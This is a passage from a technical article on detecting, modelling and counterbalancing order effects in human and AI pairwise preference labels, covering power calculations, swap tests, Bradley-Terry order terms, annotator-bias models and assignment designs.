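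These findings concern inconsistency in general. Ghafouri and colleagues define order consistency as the share of pairs on which an annotator gives the same verdict in both orders, and suggest that a low value is a sign of satisficing or anchoring. But their experiments used scores for single items and tested only repetition and rewording, so the 18.6% is not an estimate of how many preference labels depend on order.

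## How can an order effect be detected in preference labels?

The easiest test for an order effect is to count how often annotators chose the response in the first slot. Wang and colleagues reported this count for HelpSteer2-Preference. A developer can run the test on existing labels, but it is informative only if software randomly assigned the responses to slots before anyone judged them. Annotators who ignored order would then choose the first slot about half the time, even if some responses were much better than others. A share clearly above or below 50% is evidence that order changed some of the judgements.

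A better test is to show the same pair in both orders, either to different annotators or to one annotator twice. This costs more because each pair needs at least two judgements.

### Counting choices by slot

Small order effects take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the true share of first-slot choices is p. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an analyst needs about

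n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| True share of first-slot choices | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

The same numbers apply to shares equally far below 50%. Ties don't count towards the total, so if annotators call a fifth of the pairs equal, detecting 51% takes about 24,500 comparisons. In the Gallup telephone experiments, respondents chose the second of two options about 51.1% of the time. Detecting an effect of that size in a preference dataset would take about 16,000 comparisons.

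The number of comparisons needed to detect an order effect also depends on how closely matched the pairs are. In the earlier example, being second adds 0.4 to a response's log-odds of winning and being first subtracts 0.4. When the responses are equally good, the first slot wins 40% of the time, and about 190 comparisons are enough to detect the effect. When one response is ahead by 3 in log-odds, it nearly always wins from either slot, so the first slot wins 48.2% of the time and the test needs nearly 5,800 comparisons. A dataset full of lopsided pairs can therefore pass the test even if order has a large influence on close ones.

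These figures assume that every comparison is independent, but annotators usually label many pairs each. Suppose 100 annotators judge 196 pairs each, which makes 19,600 comparisons, and their personal first-slot rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The standard error of the overall share rises from 0.36 to 0.61 points, and the chance of detecting a true share of 51% falls from 80% to about 37%. More labels from the same people would help only a little, so the analyst needs more annotators.

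### Differences between annotators

When annotators' choices are pooled, a left-side share near 50% can hide strong individual preferences for opposite sides. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) lists the left and right choices of individual crowd workers who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Its methods flagged six of the 346 workers as position-biased. Four of the six split their choices between left and right 19–3, 4–19, 22–8 and 7–22. Together, those four chose left 52 times and right 52 times.

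Testing each annotator separately avoids this cancellation but can produce false alarms. If 346 annotators with no slot preference each judged 30 pairs, about five or six would by chance split their choices 22–8 or more unevenly. Some of the flagged annotators may therefore have had no bias. The paper's method is designed to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flagged annotators who are unbiased.

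Other cases leave little doubt, such as the 13 flagged workers in an image task who chose the left side every time, one of them 96 times. They were probably clicking without looking, which is a different problem from a slight preference for one side on close pairs but can produce the same overall share of left choices. If 2% of the labels came from people who always click left and everyone else ignored order, the left side would win 51% of the time. Analysts should check whether a preference for one side remains after they remove such annotators.

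An annotator's taste can also look like a slot preference. Someone who judges only 20 pairs may happen to see most of the responses they like on the left. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) therefore estimates each annotator's personal ranking and slot preference together. On 14,011 image comparisons by 94 annotators, the model had an average test error of 0.446, against 0.572 for a single ranking shared by everyone. Part of that improvement comes from the personal rankings rather than the slot preferences.

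### The same pair in both orders, with different annotators

In a swap test, some annotators see a pair of responses in one order and others see it in reverse. The analyst compares a response's win rates in the two positions. Suppose again that 75% of annotators choose the marinade reply when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. The replies haven't changed, so their quality can't explain the 13-point difference. If annotators were randomly assigned to an order, the remaining explanations are an order effect and random differences between the two groups.

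Ruling out chance for this one pair would take nearly 200 annotators per order. Few developers would pay for that, so it makes more sense to average the difference between orders over many pairs, each judged by a few people.

With one judgement in each order, the average difference is twice the distance of the first-slot share from 50%. The swap test therefore measures the same thing as the slot count, but more precisely. When software assigns slots at random, the better response may land in the first slot slightly more often than in the second, which adds noise to the count. Showing every pair once in each order removes that noise. The lopsided pairs that needed nearly 5,800 comparisons above need only about 1,100 this way (550 pairs, each judged twice). If the responses are equally good, the swap test needs just as many comparisons as the slot count, because there is no better response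 whose placement could add noise.

### Both orders, with the same annotator

To learn whether order changes a person's choice, researchers have to show that person the same pair in both orders, because comparing different people doesn't reveal whether any one of them would choose differently. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), people judged 15 pairs of model outputs in both orders. The researchers divided each annotator's number of biased pairs by 15 to get a score, then averaged the scores.

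Testing people on the same pair in both orders is difficult because they remember the first time. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, tested whether AI judges changed their verdicts on pairs of translations when the order changed, but decided against running the same test on their human annotators. They were concerned that people would recall the sentences or their earlier judgements, or would have learned something from the first viewing. They left the human test as an open problem.

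When an annotator judges the same pair of replies twice, once in each order, recall and learning could bias the result in opposite directions. An annotator who remembers their first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would hide an order effect. Another may notice a flaw in a reply only on the second viewing and switch for that reason, which could be mistaken for an order effect. A delay between the two viewings makes recall less likely, but it also gives annotators more time to change their minds.

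### Subtracting ordinary inconsistency

Some preferences reverse after a swap for reasons other than order. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response only 68% of the time. They did so for 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first rated one response "much better", and for 17 of the 29 where they had rated one "slightly better". The responses answered questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories, which should have made them easier to remember than answers to a stranger's questions.

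A labeller can be inconsistent enough to change about five out of 15 verdicts in a swap test without any order effect. A researcher who attributed all five changes to order would be mistaking inconsistency for an order effect.

The 68% figure is a poor baseline for other studies. With only 75 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 78%, and would be wider if it allowed for the small number of participants. Some of the 24 unrepeated choices may have become ties rather than reversals. If the two responses switched positions between labellings, the figure also includes any order effect and doesn't measure ordinary inconsistency alone.

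A better baseline comes from the same study, with each annotator judging some pairs again in the same order and others in reverse, after the same delay. Suppose annotators choose the same response again for 68% of the unchanged pairs and 58% of the swapped ones. The 10-point difference estimates how many more choices changed because of order. With 200 repeats of each kind, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so this difference would barely be distinguishable from chance.

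Counting extra reversals is also an insensitive way to find an order effect. Let p be the chance that an annotator chooses a particular response when it is first, and q the chance when it is second. If the two judgements are independent, apart from the quality of the responses and their order, then

agreement in the same order = ½[p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²]

agreement after a swap = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

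and the difference between them is (p − q)².

The increase in reversals after a swap is proportional to the square of the order effect, so small effects are hard to see. Suppose a response wins 40% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second. An annotator who judges the pair twice will pick the same response 52% of the time if the order stays the same and 48% of the time if it is swapped. The 20-point order effect adds only 4 points of reversals, and a 5-point effect would add a quarter of a point.

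The direction of the reversals is more informative. The chance of choosing the first slot both times is p(1 − q), and the chance of choosing the second slot both times is q(1 − p). In the example, these are 16% and 36%, so the difference is the full 20 points. This measure doesn't need a baseline, because random changes of mind are equally likely to favour either slot and cancel out. Opposite leanings also cancel out, so if half the annotators favour the first slot and half favour the second equally strongly, the order effect can be detected only from the extra reversals.

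### Position consistency and preference fairness

These measures have names in research on AI judges, and the same definitions work for people. Position consistency is the same as Ghafouri and colleagues' order consistency, and a tie in both orders counts as consistent. Shi and colleagues' preference fairness describes which slot gains from the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1, when every verdict changes in favour of the first slot, to +1, when every verdict changes in favour of the second.

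Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs in both orders and is consistent on 70. Of the other 30, 10 favour the first slot and 20 favour the second. Position consistency is 0.70. For preference fairness, Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, which gives

20 × (20/30) − 10 × (10/30) = 10.

The weights make no difference for any pair of counts, so the result here is 20 − 10. Rescaling by the 100 pairs gives a preference fairness of +0.10, a slight lean towards the second slot. When a judge picks one response in one order and calls a tie in the other, Shi and colleagues count the pair as favouring the slot the chosen response was in.

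A judge can do well on either consistency or fairness and badly on the other. Gao and colleagues measure fairness more simply, by how often a judge chooses each slot across both orders. When Mistral-Large-Instruct compared the style of translations, it changed its verdict on 29% of pairs when the order was swapped, but chose the first slot 49.3% of the time and the second 49.5%. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 48.5% of pairs and chose the first slot 70% of the time. Counting slot choices alone would have revealed GPT-4o's bias but not Mistral-Large-Instruct's inconsistency.

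Gao and colleagues also checked whether the AI judges were less consistent on pairs the human annotators had disagreed on, and found no general pattern. This is surprising if close pairs are the most sensitive to order. But disagreement among three people is only a rough sign that two translations are close, and a pair that is close for people may not be close for a model.

AI judges need a baseline as well. Shi and colleagues repeat the same prompt several times and record how often a judge gives its most common answer, which they call repetition stability. They treat reversals as evidence of position bias only if repetition stability is high, because a judge's answers can vary widely between runs. In an experiment in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), AI models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. GPT-3.5 picked the first-listed film summary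 11% of the time in one run and 49% of the time in another run of the same comparison on the same day. Anyone who had only the 11% figure would have concluded that GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the second slot.

### Agreement between annotators who saw different orders

Varying the order can distort the statistics that developers use to check whether annotators agree. Suppose two people both prefer the marinade reply, but it is Response A on one person's screen and Response B on the other's. One records "A" and the other "B", and a program that compares the letters counts a disagreement.

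Measuring agreement by the position letters annotators chose, rather than by the responses those letters stood for, can make perfect agreement look like chance. Suppose all the annotators prefer the same response in every pair, and each sees the responses in a random order. Any two annotators see the same order only half the time, so their letters match only half the time. Krippendorff's alpha then comes out near 0, although the correct value is 1. With just two annotators who always see opposite orders, alpha would be about −1.

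Broukhim and colleagues calculated a nominal alpha, which treats A, B and tie as unrelated categories, and got 0.010 for audio and 0.031 for text. They explain that, because they had counterbalanced the order, people who agreed would have recorded opposite letters. They add that counterbalancing increases disagreement between individuals, and that this probably accounts for the low values.

The mismatched letters are a coding artefact, which disappears if the analyst replaces each letter with the identity of the response before calculating agreement. Disagreement caused by order is real and remains after this relabelling. If people favour whichever response comes second, those who see opposite orders will sometimes prefer different responses.

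After relabelling, an analyst can measure the real disagreement by comparing annotators who saw the same order with annotators who saw opposite orders. The expected difference in agreement is again (p − q)². In the marinade example, two people would agree 57.7% of the time on average if they saw the same order and 56.0% if they saw opposite orders, so an order effect of 13 points reduces agreement by less than two points.

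The artefact is therefore the more likely cause of Broukhim and colleagues' near-zero values. Their participants' slider ratings, which belong to a response whatever its letter, had an alpha of 0.315 for audio and 0.228 for text. This agreement is modest but clearly above zero. The order effect was also small. Coming second added about 2.6 points to a rating, while the median gap between the two ratings when someone declared a winner was 20 points for audio and 34 for text, so few of those choices would have changed with the order.

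Broukhim and colleagues reported an ordinal alpha, coded relative to presentation order, of 0.157 for audio and 0.217 for text. Ordinal alpha also treats A versus a tie as a smaller disagreement than A versus B, so the coding may not explain all of the increase over the nominal alpha. A tie means the same thing in either order, so agreement on ties still counts when the labels are raw letters. This could be why the nominal alpha for text was slightly above zero.

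### What to record

All these tests depend on knowing which response each annotator saw in which slot, so they can't be run on a file that keeps only "chosen" and "rejected" responses. Labels that use letters, such as "a_much" and "b_slightly" in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, are useful here only if the record also identifies the response that appeared as A.

Żatuchin ran into this limit when re-analysing the experiment with the AI-written descriptions. Only 27 runs had stored how often the model chose the first-listed text. In those runs, order decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items, but Żatuchin could not check the other runs. Żatuchin recommends recording the position on every trial. Methods that correct for order need the same information. For example, *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) proposes a ranking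 model that adjusts for irrelevant features of a comparison, such as an item's place on the screen.

A usable record identifies the pair, the response displayed in each slot, the annotator and the answer, including any tie. It should also include whether the software assigned the slots at random. If someone later shuffles the responses for another purpose, the original slots should stay in a separate field so that nobody mistakes the new order for the one the annotators saw.

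Analysts can use annotator IDs to find people who favour opposite positions, match repeated judgements and calculate realistic margins of error. They can use timestamps to put each person's comparisons in sequence and look for carry-over, and to separate labels made before and after an interface change, such as moving the responses from side by side to one above the other.

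## How is an order effect written into a preference model?

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no term for order, but adding one takes a single number. If d is the quality gap in favour of whichever response came first, the extended model is

logit P(first wins) = d + δ,

where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The order term, δ, is the log-odds advantage of the first slot. It is negative when annotators favour the second slot, and when it is zero the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model again. If the two responses trade places, d changes sign and δ doesn't, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

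### One pair, judged in both orders

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare response X with response Y, 500 in each order. X wins 330 comparisons when it comes first and 270 when it comes second, so its log-odds of winning are 0.663 and 0.160. When X is second, Y has the advantage of the first slot, which gives two equations:

d + δ = 0.663

d − δ = 0.160

Half the sum is d = 0.412, and half the difference is δ = 0.251. With no slot advantage, X would beat Y about 60% of the time. If the two responses were equally good, the one in the first slot would win 56% of the time. The net first-slot preference, D = tanh(δ/2), is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

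Even 1,000 judgements leave δ fairly uncertain. Its standard error is 0.065, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.38. This means the first of two equally good responses might win anywhere from 53% to 59% of the time.

In the beef-patty example, d = 0.79 and δ = 0.30 reproduce the marinade reply's win rates of 75% on the left and 62% on the right. The fit is always exact with one pair, because two unknowns are fitted to two win rates. Testing the model requires several pairs that share one δ.

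With data on many pairs, the analyst runs a logistic regression that uses the difference in scores to predict whether the first response won. The ordinary model has no intercept. The usual way to describe an order effect is to add an intercept, δ, as *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) explains.

A reward model can have the same term. Its training loss for one comparison then becomes

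−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected + δz),

where z is 1 if the chosen response came first and −1 if it came second. After training, the developer discards δ and keeps the scores. This works only if the training file records the slots.

### Additive and multiplicative forms

Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to order effects in 1977, long before anyone trained reward models. Much of the later work is about sport, where the home team or the chess player with the white pieces has the advantage.

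Some versions multiply instead of adding. They give each item a positive strength, π = e^s, and multiply the strength of the first item by γ:

P(first wins) = γπ₁ / (γπ₁ + π₂).

The odds of a first-slot win are then γπ₁/π₂, and their logarithm is s₁ − s₂ + ln γ. The two forms are therefore the same model, with δ = ln γ. In the example, γ is e^0.251, or about 1.29, and it applies to odds, not percentages. Without a slot advantage, X's odds against Y are 1.51. Multiplying by γ gives 1.94 (330/170) when X is first, and dividing by γ gives 1.17 (270/230) when X is second.

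Turner and Firth's guide to their statistics package, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), uses the additive form. It adds δz to the difference in scores, where z is 1 if the item has the supposed advantage and −1 if its opponent has it. In their example of seven baseball teams, δ is 0.302, so playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35. Adding the term improves the fit by more than chance would usually explain (p = 0.02), but it changes the teams' scores very little. For example, Milwaukee's lead over Baltimore goes from 1.58 to 1.62.

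Published figures are easy to misread because conventions differ. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes Davidson and Beaver's model with a term of α/2 for the player with white and −α/2 for the player with black, so his α is twice δ. RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, lists 1 as the no-effect value for software that tests a multiplicative order effect.

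| Measure | Value when order has no effect | Value for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| δ, log-odds advantage of the first slot | 0 | 0.251 |
| γ, multiplier on the odds | 1 | 1.29 |
| α, in Glickman's notation | 0 | 0.503 |
| D, net first-slot preference | 0 | 0.125 |

### Ties and graded answers

If annotators can call a tie, the model needs a third outcome. Glickman describes a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, in which ties are most common when the items are close in strength, and a version by David (1988) that adds an order effect. In terms of d and δ, the three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

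e^((d + δ)/2) : ν : e^(−(d + δ)/2),

for a first-slot win, a tie and a second-slot win. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. It has no influence on the odds of a first-slot win against a second-slot win, which are still e^(d + δ).

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews another approach, which also suits graded scales. This approach assumes that each annotator has an underlying judgement on a continuous scale, and that thresholds divide the scale into answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". A tie means the judgement fell between the two middle thresholds. An order effect shifts every judgement towards one slot, so it can reverse a choice or turn a slight preference into a tie.

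The order term can be estimated only if the thresholds are symmetrical. If the analyst codes answers by slot and estimates each threshold freely, shifting all the thresholds by the same amount fits the data exactly as well as adding an order term.

How a model treats ties also affects its estimate of δ. Suppose two responses are equally good, and annotators choose the first 45% of the time, choose the second 35% of the time and call a tie 20% of the time. Davidson's approach gives a δ of about 0.25, a logistic threshold model gives 0.21, and counting each tie as half a win for both responses gives 0.20. The annotators' behaviour is the same in all three cases, so δ is comparable between studies only if they treated ties in the same way.

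### Order effects that differ between annotators

A single δ describes the average annotator, but some annotators favour the left response and others the right. Giving each annotator k a separate term, δ_k, allows for this, but most annotators judge too few pairs for a reliable estimate. For someone who chose the left response 40 times out of 40, ordinary maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate, because a larger δ_k always fits slightly better. Turner and Firth's package includes a bias-reduced method that keeps such estimates finite.

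Analysts can also treat the annotators' order terms as draws from a normal distribution around a common average, which pulls the estimates for people with few judgements towards that average. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* instead assumes that most annotators have no slot preference and looks for the exceptions. This assumption suits a workforce with a few careless members, but not one in which everybody leans slightly towards the second response.

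In a task where people judged which of two faces was older, the method flagged 17 of 94 annotators. One of them chose left 90 times and right 270 times, while another chose left 191 times and right 9 times. In a comparison of universities, the method flagged 36 of 340 annotators.

Estimating order terms together with quality scores can distinguish between workers who chose the left option equally often. In the reading-difficulty task, two workers each chose left six times out of six. The method flagged only the one whose choices matched the overall ranking three times. The other worker's choices matched it five times, so that worker may have seen the harder text on the left most of the time. Six judgements are very little evidence about either worker.

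The interface may cause a large δ_k. In the image-quality task where 13 flagged workers always chose left, the researchers later found that the platform selected the left button by default.

*From Social to Individuals* (2018) uses a linear model of personal tastes and slot preferences, so a slot preference moves the predicted answer by the same amount whether a pair is close or lopsided. The paper suggests that generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, may be better at separating tastes from slot preferences when the answers are binary.

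### Biased annotators and unreliable annotators

Many methods for combining crowd workers' labels estimate how reliable each person is but have no term for order. A well-known example is Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced. Each annotator has a reliability, η, which is the chance that they agree with the true preference:

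P(first wins) = ησ(d) + (1 − η)σ(−d).

An η of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. An η near 0 describes someone who usually picks the worse response, and the model corrects for this by reversing their labels. At an η of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 whatever the scores are, so that person's labels don't affect the ranking.

Someone who always clicks left will agree with the true preference about half the time if responses are randomly assigned to the left and right slots. Crowd-BT therefore gives them an η near 0.5, the same as someone who answers by tossing a coin. Ignoring their labels does no harm, because they contain no information about quality.

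Crowd-BT loses information when the bias is partial. Suppose an annotator judges properly 60% of the time and clicks left out of habit the other 40%, and that every pair has an obviously better response. They choose the better response every time it is on the left and 60% of the time it is on the right, so their η is about 0.8. Their right-hand choices are always correct, because they never click right out of habit, and their left-hand choices are correct only 71% of the time, but Crowd-BT gives both the same weight.

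An annotator can be biased by order and still respond to quality as strongly as anyone else. With an order term of 2 and a quality gap of 1, an annotator picks the better response 95% of the time when it is first and 27% of the time when it is second. The average is 61%, compared with 73% for an annotator with no order bias, so the biased annotator would look careless if judged by a reliability score. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same confusion in models of AI judges.

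Bugakova and colleagues designed factorBT to keep the useful part of a biased annotator's work. Their model mixes two ways of choosing. With probability w the annotator chooses on quality, and otherwise they react to irrelevant features of the task:

P(first wins) = wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(r).

Here r is the annotator's pull towards the first slot. The full model can include several features, such as a web page's background design, each with its own pull. Both w and r vary by annotator.

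This model and the additive term make different predictions about pairs in which one response is much better. Suppose an annotator chooses on quality 80% of the time and clicks left the rest of the time. Two equally good responses would each win 60% of the time on the left and 40% on the right. With a quality gap of 3, the better response would win 96% of the time on the left and 76% on the right, the same 20-point difference. An additive term that gives the same 60% and 40% for equal responses predicts 97% on the left and 93% on the right for the response that is better by 3.

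The mixture describes labellers who sometimes choose without looking at the responses, while the additive term describes labellers who look at both but are influenced by order when the decision is close. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2's lead was larger among slight preferences than among clear ones, which looks more like the additive pattern, if order caused the lead at all.

Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on 13,856 reading-difficulty comparisons and added simulated workers who always chose left. Of the methods they tried, only factorBT's accuracy stayed stable as they added simulated workers, up to as many as there were real ones. FactorBT was also the most accurate before they added any, which they take as a sign that some of the real workers favoured one side.

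The results were less clear on a set of search-result comparisons where half the added workers always chose left and the other half always chose Yandex. Both factorBT and Crowd-BT identified the better search engine, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, even though it has no term for either bias. In a simulation with about 40 judgements per worker, factorBT's quality scores correlated at 0.92 with the true scores, but its estimates of individual workers' biases correlated at only about 0.5 with the true values. It may therefore be better at correcting a ranking than at identifying biased annotators.

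### An intercept in a public leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (September 2025) describes a ranking of AI models that uses a simpler correction. People chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally shows them two responses side by side, one from that model and one from a competitor, with both names hidden. They can choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad".

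Scale AI's baseline is a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed intercept and an indicator for the language model already in the conversation. Since the company treats the left response as the first of the pair, the intercept can absorb a general preference for one side. The indicator allows for an advantage that the language model already in use has on either side, for instance because a user may prefer the response that sounds more like the earlier ones. Another version also adjusts for differences in length, formatting and loading time.

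The meaning of the intercept depends on how analysts code such an indicator. If it is 1 when the current model is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, the intercept is the slot advantage, δ, alone. If it is 0 rather than −1 when the current model is on the right, the intercept also includes the disadvantage of a competitor on the left. Both codings give the same predictions.

The intercept is the same for all participants. Estimating a separate one for each would be hard here, since about 60% of them made three or fewer comparisons.

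### Ratings on a continuous scale

When annotators rate each response separately, a win-or-lose model is no longer suitable. Broukhim and colleagues used a linear mixed-effects model for their slider ratings. A basic version is

rating = μ + β × second + annotator + response + error,

where "second" is 1 if the response came second and 0 if it came first. The average rating is μ for first responses and μ + β for second ones. Order is a fixed effect, which means that the model estimates one value of β for everyone.

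The annotator and response terms are random effects. Some annotators rate more generously than others and some responses tend to get higher ratings, so the model treats these differences as draws from two normal distributions, one for annotators and one for responses. The effects are crossed because each annotator rates many responses and many annotators rate each response. Without these terms, the model would treat 40 ratings from one generous annotator as 40 independent pieces of evidence.

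Suppose response P deserves a rating of 70 and response Q a rating of 60, and coming second adds 3 points. A generous annotator, who adds 10 to everything, sees P first and gives it 80, then gives Q 73. A strict annotator, who subtracts 10 from everything, sees Q first and gives it 50, then gives P 63. The second rating minus the first is −7 for the generous annotator and +13 for the strict one. The average is 3, which is the order effect, because each annotator's generosity or strictness cancels out within their own pair of ratings and the difference in quality cancels out between the two orders.

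Broukhim and colleagues' model also included response length, trial number, and whether people read or heard the responses. Analysts can also add a random slope, which lets an effect vary between groups such as prompts or annotators. Broukhim and colleagues used one to test whether the effect of speech on preferences differed between prompts. With a random slope for order, analysts could estimate how much β differs between annotators.

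β is measured in rating points, so it isn't interchangeable with δ. The linear model also assumes that coming second adds the same number of points to every response. This can't be true near the top of the scale, because a response that deserves 99 can gain at most one point.

### When the order effect depends on the responses

An order-by-item interaction means that δ differs between responses or pairs. Suppose annotators compare another pair, V and W, and V wins 300 of 500 comparisons in each order. Its δ is 0, compared with 0.251 for X and Y. A shared term would be about 0.13, which is too high for V and W and too low for X and Y. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the analyst should look for something that distinguishes the two pairs, such as length or difficulty.

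Testing for an interaction requires comparing log-odds, because the same δ changes the win rate of a close pair more than that of a lopsided one. Unequal changes in win rate can therefore occur without an interaction.

Hellström's sensation-weighting model predicts that the direction of the order effect depends on how good the items are. Glickman's model for chess can represent this, because its order effect changes linearly with the average strength of the two players instead of staying constant. He let it vary because stronger players may make better use of the white pieces. In 11,802 decisive games between players with similar ratings, he found a slight sign of this among the strongest players, but he calls the evidence less conclusive than his evidence on draws.

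Fitting this model to preference labels is harder than fitting it to chess. Comparisons show only differences between items, and Cattelan points out that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Chess players meet many opponents, which puts them on a common scale, but labellers rarely compare responses to one prompt with responses to another. A developer would need separate ratings, like those Wang and colleagues collected, to find out whether order works differently for good and bad pairs.

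### When the order term cannot be identified

If X had always come first, the 330 wins out of 500 would tell us only that d + δ = 0.663. X could be better by 0.663 with no order effect, or exactly as good as Y with a δ of 0.663, and any other combination with the same sum would fit equally well. Collecting more comparisons in the same order wouldn't separate d from δ, so statisticians say that δ is not identified.

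The same problem affects whole datasets. If a developer always puts the new model's responses on the left and the old model's on the right, any advantage of the left side looks like an improvement in the model. The same happens with several models if one group always supplies the first response and another always supplies the second. SEAL Showdown could not separate the intercept from the indicator if the current model always appeared on the left. Software may still print an estimate in such cases. These fits commonly include a penalty that keeps scores small, and the penalty alone then determines which of the estimates that fit the data equally well is reported.

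With three or more models, δ can be identifiable even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C. The log-odds of a first-slot win are 0.65 for A against B, 0.55 for B against C and 0.95 for A against C. Each figure includes δ once, so the sum of the first two includes it twice. Since the quality gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, δ is 0.65 + 0.55 − 0.95 = 0.25. PRIMEAPE's comparisons of five models would allow this calculation if a script had put the models in a fixed order. But the calculation relies entirely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that gaps add up. If C does unusually well against A, perhaps because its style suits the same prompts, the estimate of δ will be too high.

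Most training pairs appear in only one order. If responses are assigned to slots at random, the share of first-slot wins still shows the direction of the order effect, but estimating its size, δ, also requires information about the quality gaps. A first-slot share of 55% implies a δ of 0.20 if the responses in every pair are equally good, but about 1.0 if the quality gap is 3 in every pair.

Judging some pairs in both orders removes the ambiguity, even if one order is more common. If 900 of the 1,000 annotators had seen X first and 100 had seen it second, with the same win rates, the standard error of δ would be 0.106 instead of 0.065.

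## Which counterbalancing designs are used, and how do they work?

An order effect cancels out only if the responses appear in each position equally often. Developers can arrange this across a whole dataset, within each pair, or within each annotator's work. Most of these designs need no extra labels, but developers have to plan them before judging starts.

### Random slots on each trial

In the simplest design, software randomly chooses the order of the two responses each time an annotator opens a pair, with equal probability for each order. This requires no extra labels but often leaves individual pairs unbalanced. If three annotators judge a pair, the chance that all three see the same order is 2 × (½)³, or 25%. With two annotators it is 50%, and with five it is about 6%. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with three annotators each, about 2,500 pairs would have labels from only one order.

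Suppose responses X and Y are equally good, but annotators choose whichever comes first 56% of the time. If all three annotators see X first, the majority prefers X 59% of the time. If two see X first and one sees Y first, this falls to 53%. The order favours X in some pairs and Y in others, so the errors roughly cancel over the dataset but remain in the individual labels. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) makes the same point about an AI evaluator that preferred whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs.

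The software can randomize the order of the two responses separately for each annotator or only once for each pair. If it randomizes once per pair, every annotator sees the same order, so adding annotators does not reduce the effect of order on that pair's label.

### Balanced assignment

In balanced assignment, half the annotators who label a pair of responses, X and Y, see X first and the other half see Y first. For four annotators, the software creates four slots, two for each order, and fills them in random sequence as people arrive. If coming first helps a response, it helps X and Y equally often. This design requires no extra labels if the number per pair is already even.

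With three annotators per pair, two have to see one order and one the other. Without collecting more labels, a study can show X first to two of the three annotators in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, and Y first to two of the three in the rest. This balances the dataset but not each pair. Adding a fourth annotator balances every pair but requires a third more labels. Alternatively, an analyst can average the two answers from the same order, then average the result with the third answer. This gives both orders equal weight, but one person's answer counts for half of the total, so the result is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 2.7 annotators.

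Discarding labels can leave the presentation orders unbalanced. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in AI responses, describes a second round of annotation to replace answers that failed attention checks. In a balanced design, each replacement annotator should see the same order as the person they replace. The imbalance is harder to repair when labels are filtered by agreement, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. If three of five annotators saw the same order and it shifted their answers in the same direction, the filter would be more likely to keep all three.

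### Balance within each annotator

Even if every pair is balanced, one annotator may see the new model's response first in most of their comparisons. If that annotator tends to choose the first response, their labels will favour the new model. Setting the order by coin toss often produces this imbalance in short jobs. Over ten pairs, about 11% of annotators would see one of the two models first at least eight times. The imbalance shrinks as annotators make more comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, gives a median of 67 comparisons per annotator. If a coin toss set the order, an annotator who compared two models 67 times would usually see a given model first between 26 and 41 times.

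Two fixed lists can balance the pairs and the annotators together:

| Pair | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New model first | Old model first |
| 2 | Old model first | New model first |
| 3 | Old model first | New model first |
| 4 | New model first | Old model first |

Half the annotators get one list and half get the other. Each annotator sees each model in first position twice, and across annotators each pair appears equally often in both orders. Longer lists can repeat the pattern every four pairs, so that an annotator who stops early has still seen each model first nearly equally often.

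Lists can also keep participants from seeing the same material twice. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) divided 60 problems into four groups and made four versions of a four-task study. Within each version, every task used a different group of problems, so no participant saw the same problem in two tasks.

### Both orders for the same annotator

In this design, an annotator judges a pair and later judges it again with the responses swapped. This doubles the number of labels needed per pair, so a fixed budget covers half as many pairs. But an annotator's preference for one position, however strong, helps both responses equally.

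People may remember their first answer, so the two viewings of a pair should be far apart, for example in different halves of a session or on different days. On the first viewing, half of the pairs should have X first and the other half Y first. Otherwise every swapped pair comes late in the session, and effects of practice or tiredness look like an effect of order.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, shows one way to hide repeats from annotators. For each annotator and batch, the researchers took 40 items from early in the sequence, gave them new identifiers and mixed them in with later items. They repeated single items to measure whether people's judgements drifted, but the same method would work for pairs repeated in swapped order.

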